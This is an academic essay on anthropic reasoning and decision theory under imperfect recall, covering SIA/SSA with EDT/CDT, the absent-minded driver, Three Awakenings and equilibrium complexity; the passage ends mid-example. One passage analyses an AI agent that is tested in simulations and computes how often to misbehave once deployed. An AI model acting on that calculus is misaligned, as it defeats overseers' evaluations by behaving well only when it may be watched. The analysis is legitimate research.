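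The argument is correct if you start from a credence of 99%, but it doesn't remove the average loss of \$4.50 per person. If the people who see "false" are offered the opposite bet, their situation mirrors yours, and if you care about everybody you should count what they win and lose as well. There are then $0.99N$ winners and $0.01N$ losers again, and you would risk no more than \$99. But if the only bets on offer are bets on X, the people who see "false" have nothing to win or lose by reasoning as you do, and you still overbet.

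*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, gives the most detailed defence of an evidential agent who keeps her updated credences. He finds EDT convincing as a theory of choice, and he finds SIA, or SSA with a reference class of every observer at every moment, convincing as a theory of belief. He doesn't think the results of combining them are a reason to give up either.

DiGiovanni begins with Briggs's Dutch book against evidential thirders. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet and can see that the two bets together lose money, so she commits to taking only the first. If she can't bind herself, she wakes up believing that Tails is likely and that her choice reveals what she does at both wakings, so accepting the second bet is her best option. DiGiovanni denies that the sure loss makes accepting it a mistake, because by then Beauty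 is no longer in the position she was in on Sunday.

DiGiovanni argues that she can accept SIA even if she would commit herself to acting against it. EDT ranks the available acts, and a commitment makes some acts unavailable, but she still uses her updated credences whenever she has a decision left to make. He admits that he can't disprove the basic principle that every decision should be the best one ex ante. But he sees no reason to give weight to a world where the coin landed the other way, because that world doesn't exist. He adds that the Dutch book is a weak argument against updating if it persuades only people who already accept this principle.

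A reader objected in the comments that agents who expect to face such problems would make themselves updateless as soon as they could. Nearly all the agents in the universe would then have stopped updating long ago, which is odd if updating is correct. DiGiovanni doesn't find this odd, because those agents have a reason not to update that he lacks: their earlier selves committed to it. The reader then asked why someone who decides to become updateless should do so from the standpoint of their present beliefs rather than the ones they had at fifteen, since their fifteen-year-old self would also have made the commitment if he had known about the idea. DiGiovanni replied that using the earlier beliefs would correct a mistake only from the point of view of an imagined earlier self, and that he isn't making a mistake from his own point of view.

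He answers the charge of double counting in a similar way. An agent needs to ask both how likely each world is and what her choice reveals about other people's choices in it, and the number of copies can be relevant to both questions. A second commenter compared double counting to making purple paint. You can add the red before or after the blue, but if you do both, the paint won't be purple. The commenter argued that SIA adjusts the probabilities for the extra waking and EDT adjusts the payoffs, so an agent should use only one of them. DiGiovanni rejects the comparison because SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do, so they aren't two ways of doing the same job. He also doesn't accept that the job is to maximise ex ante value.

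The paint comparison describes the arithmetic correctly. An agent who wants the policy with the best ex ante value should adjust only once. DiGiovanni can accept this, since he disagrees only about whether an agent who already has her evidence should want that policy. He and Christiano would both tell her to commit to the 99% odds before she looks at her calculator. They disagree about what she should do if she has already looked, and for most of the evidence people have, it is too late to commit.

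### Should beliefs depend on a theory of choice?

DiGiovanni also gives an argument that doesn't rely on commitments. If we reject updating because it works badly with EDT, we should accept it again if we come to favour CDT, which works badly without it. Someone unsure which decision theory is right would then have to adjust her opinion about a coin, or about X, to match her confidence in EDT. He finds this bizarre, because how the coin landed has nothing to do with how one ought to choose. He also asks why Christiano lets principles like simplicity guide the choice of a prior but doesn't let similar principles guide updating.

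He then offers a reason for updating that doesn't mention bets. Let $R_w$ be the number of all observers in a world $w$, of whom $N_w$ have my evidence $E$. To have that evidence, I must exist and be one of those $N_w$ observers. If I exist in $w$ and am equally likely to be any of its observers, then

$$P(E \mid w) = P(\text{I exist} \mid w)\cdot\frac{N_w}{R_w} .$$

If I was certain to exist in any world suited to me, the first factor is 1 and the result is SSA with the wide class. If I was more likely to exist the more observers there were, the first factor is proportional to $R_w$ and the result is SIA. Someone who uses the minimal class rejects the assumption that I was equally likely to be any of the observers, and holds that I could only have been the person I am. DiGiovanni grants that this view has some merit. He claims only that the equal-likelihood assumption is plausible, and a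 commenter complained that he gives no argument for preferring it.

Finally, he argues that minimal SSA doesn't always lead to the best policy either. Conitzer's Dutch book is one example, and DiGiovanni adds another, about people who think alike but might not choose alike. Ten people sit in separate cubicles. If a fair coin lands Heads, one person chosen at random gets a red jacket, and if it lands Tails, all ten do. Each person in a red jacket may accept a deal that pays $1 + C$ dollars after Heads and costs \$1 after Tails. If they always accept, the group gains $1 + C$ dollars after Heads and loses \$10 after Tails, so always accepting is worthwhile on average only if $C$ is above 9.

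Suppose you use minimal SSA and find that you have a red jacket. Your credence in Heads is 1/2. If you are sure that the others choose as you do, you accept only when $C$ is above 9. But they may be influenced by unconscious factors that you don't share. If each matches your choice with a probability of 0.8, accepting adds 6.4 acceptances after Tails instead of ten, and you accept whenever $C$ is above 5.4, so you take some deals that lose money on average.

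The evidential halfer's price for the coupon fell for the same reason. The effect doesn't help the evidential thirder, who errs in the opposite direction here, refusing unless $C$ is above 63. But the example shows that an evidential agent who wanted her credences to produce the best ex ante policy would have to adjust them to the strength of each correlation. An updateless agent has the same problem if she treats the others' choices as only partly correlated with hers, but she avoids it if she evaluates the policy as one that they all follow.

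DiGiovanni's later essay, *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), generalizes the case. He argues that a strong feeling about what to choose isn't itself a reason for choosing it, and that we should use such feelings only to find possible reasons, which we then judge on their merits. By this standard, it isn't enough to say that 99% is obviously the right answer to the calculator bet. The average loss of \$4.50 looks like a better reason, but he doubts that kind of reason too. He tentatively suggests that most Dutch book arguments may fail because they show only that a pattern of choices is bad, not what is wrong with the beliefs or values behind any one choice. An agent who dislikes the pattern can make a commitment without changing her beliefs.

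There is a further cost to combining EDT with SIA, which arises when an agent can control how many copies of her exist. Suppose you have \$10 for charity. You could donate it now, or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning \$100, which you would donate instead. You can also cheaply create 1,000 copies of yourself who believe that they are still making this decision. Consider the plan of buying the ticket and creating the copies only if you win. Conditional on your following this plan, there are 1,001 people with your evidence if the ticket wins and one if it loses. SIA therefore gives winning a probability of

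$$\frac{0.01\cdot 1001}{0.01\cdot 1001 + 0.99} \approx 0.91 ,$$

and the plan seems to be worth about \$91 to the charity. It is really worth \$1, if we judge it before anyone buys a ticket. A causal thirder isn't tempted, because her decision affects the charity only if she is the original person, who still has a 1% chance of winning. An evidential agent who uses minimal SSA isn't tempted either, because at least one person has her evidence whether the ticket wins or loses.

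Philosophers call this managing the news, which means choosing an act because it would be good news to learn that you had chosen it. DiGiovanni (*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*) agrees that this is counterintuitive but doesn't think it raises a new kind of problem. He compares it to the smoking lesion, an old counterexample to EDT in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent seems to have to give up smoking merely to avoid the bad news that she has the lesion. DiGiovanni is willing to accept EDT's verdicts in such cases, so he accepts them here too.

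## What happens when the payoff depends on several choices together?

Nearly all the bets so far have had additive payoffs. When payoffs aren't additive, a causal agent can't tell what her present choice is worth until she has a view about her other choices. The two pairings are then less closely linked. A causal agent who uses SIA and expects to follow the best policy still has no reason to depart from it, but the same can be true of much worse policies.

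### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard example in 1997. A driver is going home at night along a road with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to her. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If she drives past both, she spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when she reaches one, she can't remember whether she has already passed the other.

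Taking an exit gets her home only if she drove past the first one, so the payoffs aren't additive. Her choice at the first exit also determines whether she reaches the second. If she can only exit every time or continue every time, the better plan is to continue, which is worth 1. But she can do better by randomising. If she continues with probability $p$ at each exit, the ex ante value is

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2 ,$$

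which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3.

An evidential agent who uses SSA with the minimal reference class finds this policy directly. She comes to at least one exit however the trip goes, so finding herself at an exit rules nothing out. She also takes her choice of $p$ to apply at both exits. She therefore maximises $V(p)$ itself.

A causal agent who uses SIA bases her credences on the policy she expects to follow. If she expects to continue with probability $p$ at each exit, she reaches the first exit once per trip and the second with probability $p$, so she gives them credences of $1/(1+p)$ and $p/(1+p)$. For $p = 2/3$, these are 3/5 and 2/5. Exiting now is worth $\tfrac25\cdot 4 = \tfrac85$. If she continues and this is the first exit, she will exit at the next one with probability 1/3 and get 4, or drive past it with probability 2/3 and get 1, for an average of 2. If this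 is the second exit, continuing is worth 1. Continuing is therefore also worth $\tfrac35\cdot 2 + \tfrac25\cdot 1 = \tfrac85$, so she has no reason to change her policy.

In general, continuing beats exiting by $(4-6p)/(1+p)$. If she expected to continue less often than 2/3 of the time, she would prefer to continue now, and if she expected to continue more often, she would prefer to exit. Call a policy *stable* for an agent if, when she expects to follow it, she sees nothing to gain by departing from it. The only stable policy for the causal thirder is $p = 2/3$. (She needs a way of randomising. If she expected always to continue, she would value exiting at 2 and continuing at 1. If she expected always to exit, she would be sure that this was the first exit and would want to continue, just this once.)

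The two agents follow the same policy but again expect different payoffs, 4/3 for the evidential halfer and 8/5 for the causal thirder. The thirder expects more because SIA gives extra weight to trips on which the driver reaches the second exit, and only those trips have a nonzero payoff.

| Pairing | Probability of continuing | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| EDT with SSA | 2/3 | 1.33 |
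| CDT with SSA | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT with SIA | 4/9 | 1.19 |

The causal halfer has a credence of only $p/2$ that she is at the second exit. She underestimates the chance that exiting would take her home, so she continues slightly too often.

The evidential thirder exits too often because she double-counts the effect of continuing at the second exit. A small increase in $p$ changes $V$ at a rate of $4-6p$. Of this, $4-3p$ comes from continuing more often at the first exit and $-3p$ from continuing more often at the second. When she imagines being at the first exit, she includes both effects, since she expects to use the same $p$ at the second. When she imagines being at the second exit, she includes the $-3p$ again. Her total is $4-9p$, which is zero at $p = 4/9$. This calculation holds her credences fixed while she compares policies. If she lets them change with $p$, she ends up at about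 0.53, which is still too low.

### Three Awakenings

The driver has only one stable policy for the causal thirder to find, and it happens to be the best one. Conitzer's game *Three Awakenings*, from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, is less kind to her. Beauty wakes on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, can't tell the days apart, and presses Left or Right each time. Her payout depends on how often she presses Right:

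| Presses of Right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payout | \$200 | \$300 | \$0 | \$100 |

There is no coin, and SSA and SIA both give each day a credence of 1/3, so the agents can disagree only because of their decision theories.

Conitzer supposes that Beauty is a causal decision theorist and is sure that she presses the same button on both of the other days. If she presses Left on both, pressing Right now raises her payout from \$200 to \$300. If she presses Right on both, pressing Right now raises it from \$0 to \$100. Pressing Right gains her \$100 in either case, so she does it every time and gets \$100, although always pressing Left would have paid \$200.

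An evidential agent who can't randomise presses Left, since she expects to do the same on all three days. If she can press Right with some probability $q$, the ex ante value is

$$V(q) = 200(1-q)^3 + 900\,q(1-q)^2 + 100\,q^3 ,$$

and she chooses $q = (2-\sqrt2)/4$, or about 0.146, which is worth about \$221.

That policy is also stable for the causal agent. If she presses Right with probability $q$ on the other days, pressing Right now rather than Left gains her, on average,

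$$100(1-q)^2 - 600\,q(1-q) + 100\,q^2 = 100\,(8q^2 - 8q + 1)$$

dollars, which is zero at $q = 0.146$. But she has two other stable policies:

| Probability of pressing Right | Ex ante value | Stable for CDT | Stable for EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.146 | \$221 | yes | yes |
| 0.854 | \$79 | yes | no |
| 1 | \$100 | yes | no |

At $q = 0.854$ the causal agent is indifferent between the buttons, even though no other value of $q$ has a lower ex ante value. This policy is only weakly stable, because if she expected to press Right slightly more or less often, she would want to move further away from it. Always pressing Right is much more stable, because if she expects to press Right on the other two days, pressing Left now would cost her \$100.

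The policy a causal agent follows therefore depends on what she expects of herself. If she settles on 0.146 on Sunday and trusts herself to keep to it, she has no reason to depart from it on waking. If she wakes convinced that she always presses Right, she has no reason to depart from that either. Conitzer treats this as a failure of coordination between Beauty's three selves, who can't communicate because of the memory loss.

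He then adds a coin to show how little we can learn about someone's credences from the payout. With probability 99%, Beauty plays Three Awakenings. With probability 1%, she also wakes three times, but gets \$100 for each press of Left and nothing for Right. She wakes three times in either case, so halfers and thirders agree that her credence in Three Awakenings should be 99%. A causal agent with this credence presses Right by the reasoning above and averages \$99. If she mistakenly swaps the two probabilities, she presses Left and averages \$201. The mistake roughly doubles her income, but that isn't evidence that she was right about the coin.

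Conitzer designed the game as a reply to the philosopher James Shaw, who argued in 2013 that thirders choose badly in his *Waking Game*. Beauty wakes once after Heads and four times after Tails. After Heads, she gets \$400 for pressing Left and \$200 for pressing Right. After Tails, she gets \$100 for pressing Left every day and \$200 for pressing Right every day. If she mixes the two, her payoff depends on Monday's press: \$200 for Left and \$100 for Right. Shaw doesn't let her randomise, and she is sure that she presses the same button at every waking.

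A causal thirder gives each of the five possible wakings a credence of 1/5. If she presses Left at her other wakings, she expects \$160 from Left and \$180 from Right. If she presses Right at them, she expects \$180 from Left and \$200 from Right. She therefore presses Right and always gets \$200, although always pressing Left would have averaged \$250. An evidential halfer compares the \$250 with the \$200 and presses Left. A causal halfer also presses Left, whatever she does on the other days, so in this game, unlike in Three Awakenings, causal halfers and causal thirders choose differently.

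Shaw took this as a point in favour of halfers. Conitzer disagrees, because Three Awakenings shows that a causal agent can go wrong in the same way when her credences are beyond dispute. Randomising would help the thirder here too. The best policy is to press Right about 9% of the time, which averages \$252. This policy is stable for her, but so is the worse policy of always pressing Right.

### Why the best policy is always stable

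As in these examples, a policy that is best ex ante is stable for both pairings in every finite game of this kind. To state this result precisely, we need versions of SIA and SSA for games in which the agent's policy affects how often she has to decide.

Let $I$ be an information set, and let $P(h \mid \pi)$ be the probability that an agent who follows policy $\pi$ reaches the decision point $h$. *Generalized thirding* extends SIA. An agent in $I$ gives each decision point in it the credence

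$$P_{\text{GT}}(h \mid \pi, I) = \frac{P(h \mid \pi)}{F_I}, \qquad F_I = \sum_{h' \in I} P(h' \mid \pi),$$

where $F_I$ is the expected number of times she visits $I$. For the driver, $F_I = 1+p$. *Generalized double halving* extends SSA with the minimal reference class. It assigns credences to complete courses of play, such as "drives past the first exit and takes the second". The agent excludes those that never pass through $I$ and rescales the probabilities of the rest, without giving extra weight to those that pass through $I$ more than once.

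*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* defines an equilibrium for each pairing. In a CDT equilibrium, the agent uses generalized thirding and can't expect to gain by departing from her policy at a single decision point. In an EDT equilibrium, she uses generalized double halving and can't expect to gain by changing what she does throughout her current information set. (As before, this definition treats her choices in other information sets as fixed.)

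Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied these equilibria in a 2022 working paper, *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?*, building on Piccione and Rubinstein. They showed that every policy that is best ex ante is an EDT equilibrium, and that every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. However, some EDT equilibria are not best ex ante, and some CDT equilibria are not EDT equilibria. Since a best policy always exists, an equilibrium of each kind always exists too.

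The reason the causal thirder accepts the best policy is a fact about slopes. Suppose the agent becomes slightly more likely to do $a$ in $I$. This affects every decision point in $I$, but if the change is small enough, the chance that it alters her behaviour at two of them on the same occasion is negligible. The total effect is therefore the sum of the effects at single decision points, each weighted by the probability of reaching it. In symbols,

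$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \pi(a \mid I)} = \sum_{h \in I} P(h \mid \pi)\, V(\pi \mid h, a) = F_I \cdot EU_{\text{CDT+SIA}}(a),$$

where $V(\pi \mid h,a)$ is the expected payoff if she does $a$ at $h$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. A causal agent considers changing one choice at a time, and SIA weights the places where she might be making that choice by how likely she is to reach them. So her expected utilities are the slopes of the ex ante value, divided by a number that is the same for all her options.

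*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that a policy is a CDT equilibrium exactly when it is a *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point*, or KKT point, of the ex ante value. This means that no slight shift of probability from one action to another raises the ex ante value at a rate above zero. In optimisation without constraints, we look for points where the function's slope is zero. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the maximum may instead lie at the edge of this range, with the function still rising as it reaches the edge. The KKT condition covers both cases.

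The best policy must be a KKT point, but a lesser peak can be one too, and so can the bottom of a valley, where the slope is also zero. In Three Awakenings, the best policy is at 0.146, the bottom of the valley is at 0.854, and a lesser peak is at 1, where the value has risen back to \$100. The driver's $V(p)$ is a single hill, so the causal thirder can't go wrong there.

By the theorem, a causal thirder also can't settle on a suboptimal policy in an additive game, because $V$ is then a linear function of the probabilities in the policy and every KKT point is a global maximum. Conitzer's earlier result about causal thirders follows from this.

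The factor $F_I$ doesn't affect how the agent ranks her options, so we can leave out both it and the credences. *Imperfect-Recall Games* does this by measuring every departure from a policy by its effect on the ex ante value. One reason is that if the agent never reaches $I$ under her policy, then $F_I = 0$ and she would otherwise have to form credences about an event she considers impossible. The other is that the overall result matters most for AI agents and for teams with a common goal. With this definition, a theorist can study both equilibria without choosing between SSA and SIA.

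### Does EDT with SSA coordinate better?

Jessica Taylor proved a closely related theorem in 2016 about what she called memoryless Cartesian environments, in which an agent acts repeatedly but can base each act only on what she observes at that moment. Every policy that is best ex ante in such an environment is compatible with CDT and SIA, though not every policy compatible with CDT and SIA is best ex ante. People discussing such results online have disagreed about whether an agent who uses EDT with SSA would coordinate better with herself.

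Within a single information set, the evidential agent compares whole policies by their ex ante value, so she always finds the best one, as in Three Awakenings. The causal agent can stay with a worse policy because she considers changing only one choice at a time.

With several information sets, the evidential agent can get stuck too. A small game from *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* shows both failures. We can again picture the information sets as a red room, where the agent chooses L, C or R, and a blue room, where she chooses X or Y. She gets 5 if she chooses L, wakes in the red room again, chooses R, and then chooses X in the blue room. She gets 1 if she chooses R straight away and then Y. Otherwise she gets nothing.

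| Red room | Blue room | Ex ante value | Stable for CDT with SIA | Stable for EDT with SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | X | 0 | yes | no |
| R | Y | 1 | yes | yes |
| L or R, half the time each | X | 5/4 | yes | yes |

At the policy in the top row, the causal agent can't gain by changing one choice, since she needs both an L and an R to win the 5. The evidential agent can gain by randomising between L and R at every red waking, so she does. But at the policy in the middle row, she can't gain by changing her choice in only one room either. Y in the blue room and R in the red room are each her best choice given the other, so she would have to change both at once to reach 5/4.

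EDT with SSA has this advantage only if the agent can reach the same information set more than once in one play of the game, which game theorists call *absentmindedness*. Without absentmindedness, the two kinds of equilibrium coincide. Suppose Beauty wakes in a red room on Monday and a blue room on Tuesday, and gets £2 for pressing A both times, £1 for pressing B both times, and nothing otherwise. If she expects to press B in the other room, she should press B in this one under either definition of equilibrium.

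She could avoid this problem by treating her choice in the red room as evidence of her choice in the blue one, since she would then press A in both. But the same reasoning exposed her to Conitzer's Dutch book, so it isn't a general remedy. Choosing the whole policy on Sunday is better, if she has the opportunity. Neither kind of agent will then have a reason to depart from it.

Piccione and Rubinstein's "multiselves" approach treats a forgetful player's decision points as belonging to separate selves. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extend this approach to games with any number of players in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*. They define four kinds of equilibrium of increasing strictness and prove that every finite game has at least one of each.

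### How hard are these policies to find?

An agent might try to avoid bad equilibria by calculating the best policy. This is easy for the driver, but finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is *NP-hard* in general. This means that an efficient method for doing it would also give efficient methods for a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

One proof turns a type of logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle asks whether a list of variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition on another list is satisfied, where each condition involves three variables. In the game, a condition is chosen at random, and the agent gives a truth value for each of its variables without remembering which condition was chosen or what she has already answered. She gets 1 if her answers satisfy the condition and 0 otherwise. Since her answer for a variable can't depend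 on the condition, a policy that is certain to get 1 gives a solution to the puzzle. Anyone who could always find the best policy could therefore solve all such puzzles.

CDT equilibria seem to be easier to find than EDT equilibria. Since CDT equilibria are KKT points, the agent can start with any policy and keep adjusting it in the direction in which the ex ante value rises fastest. This method, called *gradient descent* even when maximizing, gets close to an equilibrium in a reasonable time unless she needs extreme precision. In that case, the problem is complete for the complexity class CLS, at least in games where the agent can easily work out a minimum for how often she visits any information set she reaches at all. Researchers believe that CLS-complete problems have no efficient solution but aren't NP-hard. With a single information set, an EDT equilibrium is the best policy, and under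 standard assumptions even a good approximation can't be found efficiently.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* ends with the open question of whether the causal agent's easier search is a reason to prefer CDT equilibria for some purposes. If so, the reason is practical. Her search is easier because she accepts more policies, including some bad ones.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about how bad the policies she would find are in practice. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, they tested several algorithms on 61 problems with up to millions of decision points and outcomes. Some of the problems are randomly generated. In others, an agent searches for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, but has to forget everyone who turns out to be unsuitable. A third group involves testing AI agents in simulations that they can't distinguish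 from the real world.

One of their small examples of this last kind resembles the absent-minded driver. A tester may simulate an agent up to twice, deciding each time with probability 4/5 to run another test. If the agent misbehaves in a test, it gets nothing. If it passes every test, the tester deploys it, and it then gets 10 for misbehaving or 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability $p$, the ex ante value is

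$$V(p) = (0.2 + 0.16p + 0.64p^2)(10 - 9p) .$$

The best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.43. But always misbehaving, which is worth 2, is also stable for a causal agent. If the agent expects to misbehave in any later test, it gains little by passing this one.

Tewolde and colleagues compared gradient descent with *regret matching*, which chooses each action in proportion to how much better the agent would have done by always taking it. They also used Gurobi, a commercial program that is guaranteed to find the best policy if it finishes. Gurobi finished on only 28% of the problems, while gradient descent converged on 72% and a common variant of regret matching on 90%. Gradient descent found a policy at least as good as every other method's on 44% of the problems, and this variant of regret matching did so on 70%.

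On the reported problems that Gurobi finished, the faster methods also found the best policy. So bad equilibria like those in Conitzer's examples may be uncommon in these benchmarks, or at least easy to avoid. But they do occur. On one random problem, Gurobi had found a policy worth 0.69 when it ran out of time, while gradient descent reached only 0.55 and regret matching 0.65.

One can also build problems in which all the fast methods almost always fail. Suppose the ex ante value of doing something with probability $x$ is $(x^{10} - 0.1)^2/0.1$. At $x = 1$ this is 8.1. But the value falls as $x$ rises from 0 to about 0.79, so an agent who starts anywhere in that range and gradually adjusts $x$ to increase the value ends at $x = 0$, with a value of 0.1. Tewolde and colleagues can make this failure as likely, and the lost value as large, as they want by raising the exponent and lowering the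 constant.

### Other people's choices

The theorem about slopes applies to an agent whose choices depend on one another only because exact copies make them. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether a causal agent could also reach the best policy when somebody merely predicts or resembles her.

Several people have suggested that if the demon in Newcomb's problem predicts your choice by simulating you, you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation. Suppose you give each possibility a credence of 1/2. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the demon to put a million dollars in it. If you are the real person, taking one box costs you a thousand dollars. On average, taking one box is better by \$499,500, so a causal decision theorist will do it.

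If the demon is only 75% reliable, you can imagine she tosses a coin. After Heads, she decides at random whether to fill the box, and after Tails, she simulates you and fills it only if the simulation takes one box. You then make one decision after Heads and two after Tails, as Beauty does. With SIA, your credence that you are the simulation is 1/3, and taking one box is better by about \$333,000.

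A harder case involves twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to decide twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. Dorothea gets 3 if they both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if they both defect, and 0 if only Theodora defects. She believes that if she cooperates with probability $p$, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

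$$F(p) = \tfrac16 + 2p^2 - \tfrac43 p^3 .$$

We would get this formula if Theodora, who isn't a copy of Dorothea, ran three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion, then with probability 5/6 did what most of them did and otherwise did the opposite. If Dorothea reasons as though this were true, she counts six simulations and one real Dorothea, so SIA gives her a credence of 6/7 that she is in a simulation.

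As a causal agent with these credences, she has three stable policies. She can always defect, or she can cooperate with a probability of about 0.36 or about 0.88. Ex ante, the 0.88 policy is the best and the 0.36 policy is the worst.

Cooper and colleagues prove that a causal agent can find credences that make the best policy stable whenever the other people's probabilities depend smoothly on hers. If the dependence is a suitable polynomial, as in this example, she can imagine a fixed number of simulations. If it is any other differentiable function, she can use *generalised generalised thirding*, which weights each person her policy influences according to how strongly that person responds to small changes in it.

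Dorothea could equally well suppose that Theodora runs four simulations on each occasion and ignores one. Her credence that she is the real Dorothea would then be 1/9 instead of 1/7, but her stable policies would be the same. So even someone who knew that Dorothea was a causal decision theorist couldn't infer this credence from her choices.

It is also doubtful whether she should believe any of this. Theodora may think as Dorothea does without simulating anybody, and the main argument for the 6/7 is that it lets a causal agent act well. Cooper and colleagues suggest, as an independent reason, that an agent should perhaps identify with anything sure to behave exactly as she does. That could apply to a perfect prediction, but it is harder to apply to Theodora, who often acts differently from Dorothea.

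The method can fail when a tiny change in the agent's policy can cause an abrupt change in somebody else's behaviour. In some such problems, no reasonable credences will make a causal agent content with the best policy. For her credences to be reasonable in this sense, she must give some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and believe that her choice makes that copy more likely to act the same way. She must also give no credence to being in a situation that never arises under her policy.

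## Does it matter whether the agent cares about her copies?

In most of the bets so far, all of an agent's copies had the same goal, such as getting as much money as possible into Beauty's bank account. If each person the incubator creates cares only about their own money, the evidential halfer and the causal thirder disagree even about the coupon that pays £1 on Tails.

### Three ways to value the same coupon

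Suppose somebody offers the coupon for $c$ pounds to everyone the incubator creates, one person after Heads and two after Tails. An agent who values the total winnings in her world is in the same position as Beauty with her bank account, so she pays up to 67p under either pairing.

Now suppose she values the *average* winnings. After Tails, her own purchase adds only $(1-c)/2$ to the average, while both purchases together add $1-c$. The causal thirder counts her own purchase and the evidential halfer counts both, so their expected gains are

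$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac{1-c}{2} - \tfrac13 c = \tfrac13(1-2c) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12(1-c) - \tfrac12 c = \tfrac12(1-2c).$$

Both stop buying at 50p, so they still agree.

If each person values only her own money, the causal thirder still expects $\tfrac23(1-c) - \tfrac13 c$, as she did when she valued the total, and pays up to 67p. The evidential halfer still infers that the other person buys too, but she no longer values that person's money, so she expects $\tfrac12(1-c) - \tfrac12 c$ and pays only up to 50p.

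| Pairing | Values the total | Values the average | Values only her own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 67p | 50p | 67p |
| EDT with SSA | 67p | 50p | 50p |
| CDT with SSA | 50p | 33p | 50p |
| EDT with SIA | 80p | 67p | 67p |

The most a selfish agent will pay depends only on her credence in Tails. If we knew she was selfish, we could infer that credence from her maximum price without knowing her decision theory. But if we knew only that she would pay at most 50p, we couldn't tell whether she was a selfish halfer or a causal thirder who values the average.

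The agreement depends on the copies sharing a goal, such as raising their total or average payoff. Let $g_w$ be what one acceptance adds to that goal in world $w$, which is $x_w$ for the total and $x_w/N_w$ for the average. Both agents rank bets by $\sum_w P(w)N_w g_w$, because the causal agent gets the factor $N_w$ from SIA and the evidential agent gets it from her copies' acceptances. A selfish evidential agent has no reason to count those acceptances, so she ranks bets by $\sum_w P(w)x_w$, while the causal agent using SIA still ranks them by $\sum_w P(w)N_w x_w$.

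The shared goal can be kind or cruel. Armstrong imagines a Beauty who wants money only for hugging sick orphans, or only for drowning kittens, and both versions pay up to 67p. She can also care only about her own copies, for example by wanting a chocolate bar for herself rather than for Snow White, as long as she doesn't mind which copy eats it.

She might also value a pound for the other copy at $\lambda$ times a pound for herself. After Tails, the evidential halfer then counts $(1+\lambda)(1-c)$, so her limit is $(1+\lambda)/(2+\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1/2$ this is 60p. At $\lambda = -1$, where she dislikes the other copy's gains as much as she likes her own, it is zero. The causal thirder pays up to 67p in all these cases, because her purchase doesn't cause the other copy's. Armstrong suggests treating a selfish Beauty as an even mixture of a selfless Beauty and an "Anti-Beauty". The arithmetic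 works if Anti-Beauty is the agent with $\lambda = -1$. After Tails, the selfless Beauty counts $2(1-c)$ and Anti-Beauty counts zero, so the average is $1-c$, which is what a selfish agent counts.

An agent who values the average must also decide whom to average over. Let the world contain $\Omega$ other people who get no coupon but whose welfare she includes. Two purchases after Tails then add $2(1-c)/(2+\Omega)$ to the average, and one purchase after Heads subtracts $c/(1+\Omega)$. The evidential halfer's limit becomes

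$$\frac{2+2\Omega}{4+3\Omega},$$

which is 50p with no outsiders, about 65p with ten and close to 67p with thousands. The same fraction is the credence in Tails that SSA gives if the reference class contains the $\Omega$ outsiders. So an agent can get the same price by averaging over more people or by widening her reference class. Armstrong notes this resemblance and points out that an agent who averages only over her copies avoids the problem.

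### Total and divided responsibility

Copies may also have to make one decision together. Armstrong imagines all of Beauty's copies voting on a policy that goes ahead only if they are unanimous. The copies are identical, so they all vote the same way. Each could take *total responsibility* for the result, because the policy would have failed if she had voted against it. Or each of the $N_w$ copies could take *divided responsibility* and credit herself with $1/N_w$ of the result.

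Let $Y_w$ be the value of the policy in $w$. An agent who uses SIA and divides responsibility gives it a value proportional to

$$\sum_w P(w)\,N_w\cdot\frac{Y_w}{N_w} = \sum_w P(w)\,Y_w .$$

An agent who uses SSA with the minimal reference class and takes total responsibility has credences proportional to $P(w)$ and counts all of $Y_w$, so she gets the same sum and the two agents always vote the same way.

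In an early 2011 version of his paper, Armstrong suggests we could call divided responsibility the causal position and total responsibility the evidential one. These labels fit the coupon case, where a copy's share of the joint gain equals the gain from her own purchase, but they don't fit a unanimous vote. A causal agent who expects her copies to vote yes believes her own no would defeat the policy, so she counts all of $Y_w$. If she expects them to vote no, her vote changes nothing and she counts zero. Neither amount is the $Y_w/N_w$ that divided responsibility assigns her. Divided responsibility with SIA therefore matches total responsibility with SSA exactly, but this is not always a match between CDT and EDT.

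This match is also easy to get, because the agent divides by the same number that SIA multiplied by. She needs a reason for dividing other than to get the match.

### Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem

A contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as Psy-Kosh devised a problem of this kind without copies or memory loss. The discussion page *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* gives a version with ten people who all want to help the same charity. They sit in separate rooms while the organiser tosses a fair coin. After Heads he makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider", and after Tails he makes nine of them deciders. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but not how many others there are. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay", and he makes a donation:

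| | Heads, one decider | Tails, nine deciders |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yea | \$100 | \$1,000 |
| All deciders say nay | \$700 | \$700 |
| They disagree | cannot happen | \$0 |

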